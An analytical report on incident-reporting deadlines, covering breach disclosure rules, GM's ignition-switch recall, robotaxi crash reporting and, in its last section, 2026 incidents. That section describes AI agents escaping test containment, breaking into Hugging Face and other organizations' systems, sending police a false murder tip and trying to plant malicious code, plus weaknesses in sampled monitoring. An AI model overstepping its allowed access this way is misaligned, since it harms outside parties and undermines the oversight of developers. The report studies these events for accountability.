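The SEC saw this problem and required companies to make the decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. Its examples of unreasonable delay include deliberately holding a committee meeting later than usual and changing internal procedures to allow a longer assessment. This rules out the crudest tactics, but the precise four-day limit still depends on the same vague phrase as many state laws, and companies usually have the most room to delay before they make the decision.

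The Attorney General can also postpone the filing by up to 30 days, then another 30 and then another 60, after which any extension also needs an SEC order, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

A third approach, reasonable belief, comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It requires operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial incident to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. This deadline is harder to postpone than one that starts with a company's own finding, because CISA could argue that the evidence on day 3 would have convinced any reasonable company, even if managers say they were unsure until day 20. Operators must also report a ransom payment within 24 hours, and the date of a payment is hard to dispute.

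These duties depend on a final rule that has taken years to write. Congress's timetable called for the rule in the fall of 2025, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA moved its target to May 2026, then held more public meetings in June after a lapse in government funding delayed them. In July, CISA expected to finish the rule in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rule was still unfinished on September 21, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* (2026).

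Khan (2026) pointed out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that four years after Congress passed the law, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. This has been one of the difficulties, because without a definition a company can't know which events start the 72-hour deadline.

### Uber and Yahoo

In November 2016 hackers told Uber that they had stolen its data, including records on about 57 million passengers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through a program meant to reward people who report security flaws. The public found out in November 2017, after a new chief executive had taken over. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation into the company's data security and of concealing a felony.

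Yahoo's security staff learned in December 2014 that Russian hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of users. The company told the public in September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon. In 2018 Altaba, what remained of Yahoo after the sale, paid a $35 million penalty to the SEC for misleading investors.

None of the three rules applied at the time. The table shows roughly what each would have required.

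| Rule | Uber, aware in November 2016 | Yahoo, aware in December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| EU 72 hours | Report to the regulator in November 2016 | Report to the regulator in December 2014 |
| Cyber item of Form 8-K | Nothing, since Uber wasn't yet listed | Disclosure four business days after Yahoo found the theft material |
| CIRCIA | Report in November 2016, if the rule covered Uber | Report in December 2014, if the rule covered Yahoo |
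| 30-day state limit | Notice to victims in December 2016 | Notice to victims in January 2015, if the law covered the stolen data |
| What happened | Public in November 2017 | Public in September 2016 |

Yahoo's case shows the weakness of a deadline that runs from the company's own finding. Its security staff knew about the theft, but the SEC found that Yahoo had not properly assessed whether it needed to tell investors. Under the cyber item, the four days wouldn't have started until Yahoo had made that assessment. The SEC could have argued that nearly two years was an unreasonable delay, but only after finding out what the security staff had known.

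The deadline mattered less in Uber's case. State laws already required the company to notify drivers whose license numbers the hackers had taken, and federal officials were asking about its security. A fixed deadline would have made the violation easier to prove, but it probably would not have changed the mind of someone willing to mislead investigators. Sullivan's conviction may do more to deter others, since a security chief who hides a breach now risks a criminal conviction as well as his employer's money.

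### Reporting before the facts are in

Critics of short deadlines argue that they force companies to report before they understand what happened. Tripwire, a security company, doubts that any organization can fully understand a breach within 72 hours, because an attacker may have been in its systems for months. Mitchell (2023), in *Leading cyber group warns of 'security risks'*, reports that Harley Geiger of the Center for Cybersecurity Law and Policy warned that the SEC's short deadline creates security risks. If a company hasn't yet removed the intruders, they may learn from its public filing that they have been noticed, and others may learn that the company is vulnerable. Peirce (2023), an SEC commissioner who voted against the rule, thought the agency had failed to explain why the rule was needed, given its earlier guidance on disclosing cyber incidents.

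The first filings under the cyber item gave the critics some support. In January 2024 Microsoft used it to disclose that Russian state hackers had read some employees' email, but said it hadn't yet determined whether the incident was likely to materially affect its finances. Other companies filed similar notices. In May 2024 the head of the SEC division that oversees company filings asked companies to use a different item for incidents they hadn't found to be material, because investors might otherwise mistake them for serious ones. That made the cyber item more informative, but filing under the other item is voluntary and has no deadline.

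Notices to victims are often uninformative too. Only 30% of companies gave details of their breaches in 2025, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's annual report, as summarized in Insurance Journal's *ITRC* (2026). Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found letters for 1,647 breaches from that year, and only 17% named a specific method of attack. Short deadlines can't explain most of this, because the most common gap between a breach and its notice was 91 to 180 days, so many companies had months to learn more. Fear of lawsuits seems a more likely reason, and a longer deadline wouldn't reduce it.

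Staged reporting is a better way to handle incomplete facts. Under the GDPR, an organization can notify the regulator of a breach within 72 hours and send the details later. Under the SEC's cyber item, a company can similarly file without information it doesn't have and amend the filing when it does. US health care companies have improvised their own version. According to Comparitech, they often enter a placeholder of 500 or 501 victims on the federal reporting website while they work out the real number.

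Waiting for a complete investigation before notifying victims can seriously harm them. Ventura Orthopedics, a medical group, suffered a ransomware attack in July 2020 and at first believed the attack had exposed only one patient's data. It began notifying the others in September 2023, 38 months after the attack. An early public notice with an uncertain count of affected patients would have let patients watch for fraud, though it would also have worried some whose data was safe.

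Companies can also notify victims in stages. In the Kaiser case, California's attorney general argued that the company should have told each group of people as soon as it identified them, without waiting for its internal investigation to end. Notifying in stages addresses much of the objection about accuracy, because the first group's notice is already correct for them.

Staged reporting can still alert attackers, but the first report doesn't have to be public. Under CIRCIA, the company sends it to the government, which can warn other likely targets while the company removes the intruders. DFRLab's *Who's Afraid of the SEC?* (2023) defended the SEC's public approach because investors and security researchers also need the information. Both arguments are reasonable, and a rule can address both by requiring a confidential report within 72 hours and a public one by a set deadline a few weeks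 later.

The paperwork is a harder problem to solve. A 2023 Homeland Security list contained 52 federal cyber reporting requirements, according to CSIS's *Are Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Working?*, and a company with customers in every state must also consider 51 breach laws. In the first three days after an attack, the people filling in the forms may also be trying to stop it. A short first notice that several agencies accept would take them far less time than a longer deadline would add to the victims' wait.

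## Vehicles: the General Motors ignition switch and automated-driving crashes

US carmakers have five working days to tell their regulator about a safety defect, a much shorter limit than any state sets for notifying victims of a data breach. In February 2014 General Motors (GM) reported a faulty ignition switch exactly five working days after a company committee decided on a recall, but its engineers had first looked into the fault in November 2004.

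GM had put the switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small cars. The switch took less force to turn than GM's specification required, so a heavy key ring or a driver's knee could knock the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This shut off the engine and disabled the airbags, according to a review in the legal journal Jotwell.

### Who knew what

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. In *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, Valukas (2014) found that engineers, lawyers and managers had each known some of the facts about the fault.

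| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, approves it although it falls short of the specification. |
| November 2004 | Engineers open an inquiry into Cobalts that shut off when a driver's knee hits the key. |
| March 2005 | Managers close the inquiry without a fix, citing cost and time. |
| December 2005 | GM tells dealers to advise customers to take heavy items off their key rings. |
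| April 2006 | DeGiorgio approves a stronger switch but keeps the old part number. |
| February 2007 | A Wisconsin state trooper links the switch to airbags that failed in a fatal crash. |
| 2010 | Outside lawyers warn GM that a jury could award punitive damages over airbag failures. |
| Summer 2011 | GM's lawyers and engineers meet, and an engineer begins a new investigation of the airbags. |
| April 2013 | Lawyers for a dead driver's family show that GM changed the switch without changing its number. |
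| December 17, 2013 | GM's recall committee considers the problem and asks for more analysis. |
| January 31, 2014 | The committee decides on a recall. |
| February 7, 2014 | GM notifies the regulator. |

The engineers who handled the early complaints knew that a Cobalt could stall in traffic. They classed this as a matter of customer convenience because the driver could still steer and brake, though with more effort. Because of this classification, GM weighed the cost of a fix against its benefit, and a better switch would have added about 90 cents to the price of a car. If the engineers had classed the fault as a safety defect, the law would have required a recall whatever the cost.

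They seem not to have realized that the airbags stopped working when the key moved. The engineers who later investigated the airbag failures didn't know that the switch was causing them. They noticed that the failures affected Cobalts up to the 2007 model year but not later ones, which should have suggested that GM had changed a part. But the new switch had the same part number as the old one, and DeGiorgio told them that he hadn't made any relevant change, so they spent years looking for other causes.

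GM's lawyers saw the crashes as separate lawsuits. They could settle a case for up to $5 million without asking the general counsel, who could therefore miss a pattern across settlements. According to Insurance Journal (2014), lawyers failed to heed warnings about punitive damages, and a product safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot.

NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas as saying that the fault also passed through "an astonishing number of committees". He could not determine who, if anyone, had made the decisions. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, described a habit known inside the company as the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and then leaves with no intention of carrying it out.

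The state trooper, who had none of these difficulties, was investigating a single crash from October 2006 in which two teenagers died. He noted that the key had been out of the "run" position and that the airbags hadn't opened, and he found GM's bulletin to dealers about the switch. Within four months of the crash, he suggested that the key's position might explain why the airbags hadn't opened. GM's legal department had a copy of his report in its files in 2007, seven years before the recall.

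The recognition delay was more than nine years if the first signal was the inquiry of November 2004, or nearly twelve if it was DeGiorgio's approval of the weak switch. The reporting delay, measured from the committee's decision, was seven calendar days, so a one-day limit would have brought the recall forward by less than a week.

### Was it a cover-up?

Valukas found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up. GM said that 15 employees had left the company and that it had disciplined five others (General Motors' *GM Receives Extremely ‘Thorough,’ ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Valukas Report* (2014)). Those who left included a vice president for regulatory affairs and a senior product liability lawyer.

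In a letter to Valukas, the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called his report a corporate defense against criminal charges. The group objected that GM had long known stalling was a safety defect, because it had fought and lost a court case on that point. Carmakers had issued more than 300 safety recalls over stalling, according to the group's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*. If GM did know this, the engineers' "convenience" label was harder to excuse than a misunderstanding about airbags. Valukas also chaired a law firm that had worked for GM, so some suspicion of his report was reasonable.

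In a 2015 settlement with federal prosecutors, GM admitted that some employees had known by about the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags. GM then took about 20 months to tell the regulator. Confusion, made worse by a reluctance to spend money, seems to explain most of the first seven years or so of the delay, but it explains the last 20 months much less well.

In May 2014 GM paid a civil fine of $35 million, the most the law then allowed, for missing the five-day deadline. Its 2013 revenue was about $155 billion, so the fine equaled roughly two hours of sales. GM paid another $900 million in the 2015 settlement. A compensation fund paid about $595 million to victims and their families and accepted claims for 124 deaths, compared with the 13 that GM had acknowledged at the time of the Valukas report. Prosecutors didn't charge any individual employee, and the managers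 who closed the inquiry in 2005 had no reason to expect to be penalized personally.

### Why the five-day notice didn't catch it

Under a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulation, a carmaker must report a defect within five working days of determining that it is related to safety. If GM made that determination when its committee decided on Friday, January 31, 2014, it reported on time the following Friday. The 45 days between the committee's two meetings and the nine years before them did not count toward the deadline.

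NHTSA rejects that reading and holds that the duty also applies when a company should have determined that it had a safety defect. GM admitted in May 2014 that it had missed the deadline. NHTSA's interpretation makes the rule stricter than its wording suggests, but only after someone has obtained the company's records. In 2007, NHTSA had not itself concluded that there was a safety defect, so it would have had difficulty fining GM for failing to do so.

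The regulator did have information of its own. In 2000, after failures of Firestone tires on Ford vehicles killed many people, Congress passed the TREAD Act, which requires large carmakers to send NHTSA early-warning data every quarter, whether or not they think they have a defect. The data include claims of death and injury, counts of complaints and warranty repairs, and reports from dealers.

By the Center for Auto Safety's count, GM sent NHTSA 2,004 claims of death and injury involving the recalled models through 2013. The group says the data showed deaths from the switch as early as 2004. But the claims cover crashes of every kind, which made it harder to pick out those involving the switch. Carmakers sort claims by broad categories such as airbags, engine or electrical system. If one lawyer blamed the airbags and another a stalled engine, the two claims would appear in different categories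 with nothing to connect them.

NHTSA's staff still spotted the airbag failures. In 2007 the head of one of its divisions proposed an investigation, but the agency decided that the Cobalt's record didn't stand out enough from those of similar cars. It reconsidered in 2010 and again did nothing. A NHTSA contractor had examined the same Wisconsin crash as the state trooper and also noted the position of the key. Early-warning data can stop a company from keeping a pattern to itself, but they shorten the wait only if the regulator has people who can recognize the pattern.

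### Recalls that follow other recalls

GM announced more than 80 recalls in 2014, most of them for faults other than the ignition switch. The maker of the glucose monitor had similarly sent its late reports in the month of its recall. *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022) examined whether carmakers across the industry time their recalls to follow another company's, as the theory of clustered announcements suggests.

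A study of 3,117 recalls from 1966 to 2013 found that 73% of them came in clusters, according to *Study*, an article in Ratchet+Wrench, a trade magazine for repair shops. On average, a cluster lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 recalls. The carmaker whose recall started the cluster suffered a 67% larger fall in its share price than those that followed. For example, if the followers' shares fell 0.6%, the leader's fell about 1%.

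The 73% figure makes the clustering look stronger than it was. Over the whole period, carmakers announced an average of six recalls every 34 days, so a typical cluster had one or two more than an ordinary month. The figures imply roughly 300 clusters, which would cover about 58% of the 48 years if they didn't overlap. In that case, recalls were about twice as frequent inside clusters as outside them. Some such difference would appear in any data divided into busy and quiet periods, so the case for deliberate timing depends on the statistical model and the share prices.

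The share prices give carmakers a clear motive to wait for a competitor to announce a recall first, but they don't prove that any carmaker did. Shared suppliers can cause clusters of recalls, just as they can cause clusters of earnings warnings, and share prices may fall most after the first recall because it gives investors the most new information. The study also can't measure how long a carmaker that recalled later had known about its defect.

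That last gap would be easy to close. Kaitlin Wowak, one of the researchers, told the Mendoza College of Business that NHTSA doesn't require carmakers to report the date they learned of a defect, while FDA requires this for the products it regulates. She and her colleagues recommend that NHTSA require the date too. Carmakers already have to send NHTSA a chronology of the events behind each recall, which is how the public learned in February 2014 that GM's inquiry dated from 2004. A single required date would be much easier to compare across thousands of recalls, though companies may leave the field blank or fill it in wrongly, as has happened with late device reports.

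### Reporting crashes instead of defects

In June 2021 NHTSA began requiring companies to report individual crashes of cars that partly or fully drive themselves, whether or not the company has decided that the car is defective. This incident-reporting rule, *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), has applied to companies putting AI on public roads for five years.

The order covers two kinds of technology. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, can steer and control speed, but a human driver has to watch the road. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does the driving itself. For both kinds, a crash counts only if the system was on during the crash or at some point in the 30 seconds before it.

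NHTSA relaxed the order on June 16, 2025. The table compares the two versions, using NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) and *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

| Crash or event | Before June 16, 2025 | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to the hospital, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | 1 day, then an update within 10 days | 5 days |
| Airbag opens, nothing worse | 5 days | 5 days |
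| Tow truck needed, automated driving | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow truck needed, driver assistance | 5 days | No report |
| Minor damage, automated driving | Monthly, all crashes | Monthly, some crashes |
| No crashes in a month | Monthly confirmation | No report |

The time limit runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash, which is a strict starting point, as it is for drug and device reports. Notice includes information from any source and in any form, such as a signal from the car, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, even if the company hasn't verified it. The company reports what it has by the deadline and sends an update the following month if it learns something important.

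NHTSA had practical reasons for extending the crash-reporting deadline from one day to five. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet the one-day limit, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. The four extra days make little difference if NHTSA wouldn't have read the report during that time. Most companies also called NHTSA directly after a particularly serious crash.

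Under the old order, a robotaxi's developer and operator might both have had to report the same crash. Now only one has to, unless they have different information. NHTSA found the duplicate reports confusing and of little use to investigators, but a company that expects its partner to report a crash has a strong reason to report it honestly. The monthly confirmation also encouraged honest reporting, because a company with no crashes to report had to say so in writing. Now, a company that files nothing may have had no crashes or may have left one out.

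In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the crash-reporting order but complained that the new version did little about underreporting.

The order runs until April 2028. In its May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form after considering 14 public comments, and said it plans to make it a permanent regulation. It rejected requests to collect near-miss reports and the number of miles driven. The order then covered 106 companies, and NHTSA expected about 9,600 reports a year, each taking roughly two hours' work.

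NHTSA publishes the reports every month. Companies can ask it to withhold three items: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The public files give only the month and year of each crash, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. So an outsider can spot a report that is six months late, but can't check whether a company met a five-day deadline.

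### Crashes the company doesn't see

A strict definition of notice doesn't shorten the wait if the company hears about a crash late. Ford learned of a fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks afterward, and of another in Philadelphia when federal crash investigators contacted it after a month. Consumer Reports (2026) took both examples from the investigators' report, which found that Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise but hadn't set up that collection to transmit crash data. Despite these delays, Ford could have met the reporting deadline both times by reporting each crash within a day of hearing about it.

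Consumer Reports wants any company technically able to monitor its cars to be required to find and report their crashes. NHTSA replied that notice of a crash already includes information from any source, not only data from the car. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that collects less information still has less to report.

Companies that collect more crash data also look worse, because they have more crashes to report. Tesla accounted for 2,308 of just over 2,600 driver-assistance crashes reported by August 2025, according to heise online's *US authority investigates*. Tesla has more of these cars on the road than anyone else, but it can also learn of a crash almost immediately from the car itself. A rival that relies on customers to call will report fewer crashes, and the published counts don't adjust for fleet size or for how companies learn of crashes.

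### Tesla's late reports

Even Tesla's data didn't always lead to prompt reports. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into crashes that Tesla had reported several months or more after they happened, although most were due to be reported within one or five days. Tesla had sent many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. It attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed, according to NHTSA (2025).

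NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a September letter to Tesla, lists 123 reports that may have been late. For each one, the agency asked when Tesla first received notice and why the report took so long. In a revised October letter, NHTSA also asked about two possible technical causes. Some cars may have had a faulty communications part, and some of Tesla's data sources had failed to identify crashes as intended.

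The two causes have different consequences under the order. If a car never sent its crash data, Tesla may not have had notice until someone told it about the crash, and a report months later could still be on time. If the data reached Tesla's servers on the day of the crash but the software did not flag them for 150 days, Tesla arguably had notice that day, even if no employee had seen the data, because the definition includes electronic reports from vehicles. The report would then be 145 days late under the five-day limit.

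NHTSA also asked Tesla why it hadn't reported a crash that killed four people, which the agency had found in a news article. It asked, too, what Tesla does when a customer or a lawsuit alleges something that the company's own data don't support. The order requires Tesla to report such allegations anyway. NHTSA made no findings in the letters, so they don't establish that Tesla broke the rule. Some of the reports exist only because Tesla went back through its data, as BD did with its old service records.

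Another problem is that the possible fine stops growing once it reaches a cap. NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series. If all 123 reports were late and formed one series, the possible fine would reach that maximum after 41 days.

### Cruise's punctual report

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

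Cruise sent NHTSA its report the next day, within the one-day limit. The report and the update due within ten days both described the collision but left out the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met with officials on October 3.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel concluded that employees had meant to play all of it but a poor internet connection had interfered, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging to officials.

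The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and the dragging then became widely known. The public had waited 22 days for the fact that mattered most in judging the car's safety. A study of deadlines would still count Cruise's report as a success, because its reporting delay by the usual measure was one day.

Cruise later paid NHTSA $1.5 million and another $500,000 in a criminal settlement in which it admitted filing a false report. Those fines came about a year after the crash. The suspension came three weeks after it and stopped the company's driverless service in the state, so it was probably a much stronger warning to other robotaxi companies.

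The current order wouldn't necessarily produce a better report. A company must describe what happened after a collision in its written account, but that is one of the three items it can ask NHTSA to keep from the public. In 2026 NHTSA rejected proposals for independent verification of reports because checking them first would cause delays. That is a good argument against verification before the deadline, but it doesn't apply to evidence the company already has. Cruise had the video within hours, so a rule could have required it to attach the full recording to its first report.

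## AI incidents of 2026: when each was noticed, reported and published

NHTSA's public files give only the month and year of each robotaxi crash. The AI developers that disclosed incidents in 2026 often gave more precise dates, so outsiders can calculate some of their delays to the day. In each incident in the table, a developer or an outside tester was running AI models that acted on other people's computer systems or websites without permission. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests what AI models can do, reported the last incident.

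| Incident | Happened | Noticed | Affected parties told | Published | Days to notice | Days from notice to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models breach Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19 | July 20 | July 21 | 8 | 2 |
| Anthropic models enter three organizations' systems | April or later | July 23 | July 27 | July 30 | 84–113 for the earliest | 7 |
| A fourth Anthropic case of the same kind | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 | 182–242 | 9–39 |
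| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 | 72 | 11 |
| Models tested by AISI target people online | July 25–28 | July 28 | By August 4 | August 4 | Up to 3 | 7 |

The organizations themselves supplied the dates on which they noticed each incident. The ranges are for events that Anthropic dated only to the month.

The organizations published these incidents quickly by the standards of other industries, whether or not a law required it. Each incident became public within 11 days of the date the organization said it had noticed it, except possibly the fourth Anthropic case. US companies typically take more than a month to notify the victims of a data breach. Anthropic's long delays came before it noticed the incidents. OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret because its staff had seen warning signs since May.

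### OpenAI: two days or 56

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. They were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table uses dates from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

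| Date | What staff knew or decided | Days until OpenAI told Hugging Face | Days until it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet when they weren't allowed to | 55 | 56 |
| June 27 | Responders trace a security alert to a cyber test, and on-call staff advise that it needn't stop | 23 | 24 |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal system | 15 | 16 |
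| July 19 | Another alert leads to an investigation | 1 | 2 |
| July 20 | Staff find evidence linking the agents to the Hugging Face breach | 0 | 1 |

After the July 5 discovery, OpenAI took the internal system offline and added restrictions. It resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and the Hugging Face breach began four days later.

Hugging Face detected the breach itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company again. The two companies then worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

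In May, OpenAI's staff saw a failure to keep the agents contained. The breach itself began 46 days after May 26, so the 56-day figure doesn't mean that OpenAI hid the breach for eight weeks. The publication delay is 56 days if the failure is the loss of containment and two days if it is the breach. The longer figure seems more useful for judging OpenAI's safety procedures, because the early warnings came while there was still time to prevent the breach. An outside company was also already involved, since on May 26 agents doing unrelated research work used Hugging Face users' accounts without permission. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July breach.

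OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. Part of the problem resembled GM's. An internal team saw agents exchanging messages in May, and responders saw it again on June 27, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't appreciate that it was happening or why it mattered.

The June 27 decision is more troubling because the alarm worked, and the people who investigated identified the right test but let it run. Stopping it might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which came from later runs, but a broader investigation could have led OpenAI to keep its cyber tests paused. Nothing in the chronology suggests deliberate concealment. OpenAI found a flaw in another company's software on July 5 and told that company the next day, so it could evidently notify outsiders quickly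 once it recognized a problem.

By July 20 OpenAI also had very little to gain from staying quiet. Hugging Face had already announced the breach, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, so the chance of exposure within the following week was probably close to 100%. The two-day figure is therefore weak evidence of how fast OpenAI would disclose a breach that nobody else had noticed.

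OpenAI published on July 21, one day after taking its first containment measures. It didn't stop all training and use of the main research model until July 25, and it found and shut down one more version from the same family on July 29. OpenAI was able to announce the attack before fully containing it, although companies that oppose short deadlines often argue that containment has to come first.

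### Anthropic searches its old tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on July 23 to review transcripts, the step-by-step records of what its Claude models had done. That day it found signs that models had reached the internet when they shouldn't have, and it stopped all its cyber tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs, a recognition delay of one day. It sent notices to the three affected organizations on July 27 but had reached only two of them when it published on July 30.

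The tests came from Irregular, an outside security company. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the test environment connected to the internet. Neither company knew about it until the review.

Anthropic emphasized that it had found the incidents through a proactive review, and it deserves some credit for that. The two organizations it reached hadn't noticed the incidents, so it could probably have kept them secret for a long time. In the most serious case, a model gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. But the transcripts of the earliest incident had existed since April, and Anthropic did not start looking until two days after a competitor's announcement.

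The timing resembles the way carmakers' recalls cluster after a competitor's bad news, but the explanation seems to be different. In the theory of clustered announcements, companies release news they have been holding back. Anthropic's dates suggest that it found its own incident after OpenAI's announcement. A competitor's admission can therefore shorten detection delay as well as publication delay, by giving a company a reason to look.

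The July search was also incomplete. To save time, Anthropic had used AI agents to choose which transcripts to examine, and the agents missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and was preparing to review the incidents. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which was the oldest of the four. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed the January incident on September 9.

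Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The main text of Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, discusses the three incidents disclosed in July but does not mention a fourth. Anthropic may still have been notifying the people affected or checking the remaining transcripts, and either would reasonably explain a short wait. But readers of the August post would have had the wrong total.

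Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the work of getting a model to behave as its developers intend. By September it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing with their tasks. It said it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

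Anthropic's first report was fast but gave a wrong explanation, which critics of short deadlines could reasonably cite. The error didn't stop Anthropic from warning the affected organizations, and the company corrected it 41 days after the first report. If Anthropic had waited for the better explanation before saying anything, the organizations would have spent those weeks unaware that a model had been in their systems. Still, the first explanation was the more flattering one, which is a good reason to treat an organization's early account of causes as provisional.

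### The Philadelphia tip

Anthropic evidently didn't learn of the false murder tip from the wider search, and discovered it 19 days after publishing the results. Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the tip while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade actions such as logging in, creating accounts and buying things, but not submitting forms.

After discovering the tip, Anthropic shut down the testing process and added a check for future tests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic notified the police on October 7 and met them the next day.

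Besides objecting to the delay, the police said that an AI system posing as someone with knowledge of a homicide was serious, even though their own safeguards had limited the tip's effect. According to ABC News, they also wanted Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards so that its models couldn't affect city systems without the city's knowledge.

Anthropic included the tip in a report on several kinds of unintended behavior. The company said the cases had minimal real-world effect and were significantly less severe than the hacking incidents. Some of the other cases involved federal, state and local government websites, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also turned off internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior.

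These views of the tip's severity can be reconciled. A tip in a spam folder did less damage than a breach of a company's database, but it could have wasted detectives' time or misled a victim's family if it had gone further. The disagreement matters because an organization decides how urgently to act based on its own view of the harm. Anthropic notified the hacked organizations four days after its first signal and the police after nine. It may have considered notifying the police less urgent, or it may have been preparing to notify several agencies together, in which case the agencies whose incidents it had confirmed first would have waited for the rest.

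### A tester reports its own test

AISI's incident had the shortest detection delay of the five. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. Starting July 25, some agents acted against real people and organizations. On the morning of July 28, a security alert flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff started reviewing the agents' activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour.

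They found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test. It notified GitHub, which hosts the project, then published on August 4, a week after the alert.

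A tester's reasons to disclose differ from a developer's. AISI doesn't sell Mythos 5, so it loses no customers by reporting the model's bad behavior. But it relies on developers to give it models with the filters removed, which is a reason to stay on good terms with them. AISI also admitted in the report that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It was therefore a parallel reporter for the two developers' models and the organization responsible for the test.

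When two organizations have records of the same incident, outsiders can compare their accounts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on October 23, 80 days after the first report and alongside an independent one. It reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of 43 runs, which matches AISI's figures. Delaying the first report until this more detailed account was ready would have gained little.

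### Why so much went unnoticed

Before the July incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran. For most tests, it ran automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterward. That is a weak way to find rare incidents. The first three incidents took place in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched in July. Suppose a company reviews a random 1% of runs and always recognizes an incident when it reviews one. The chance that it finds at least one of the six is:

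1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%

Reviewing 10% of the runs would raise the chance to 47%. That figure still overstates how well sampling works, because four of the six runs belonged to one incident. The other two incidents each occurred in a single run, so a 10% sample would have a 10% chance of catching each one. Anthropic hasn't said it used either percentage, but any small sample would probably have missed most of what the full search found.

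METR had doubts about Anthropic's monitoring as well. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

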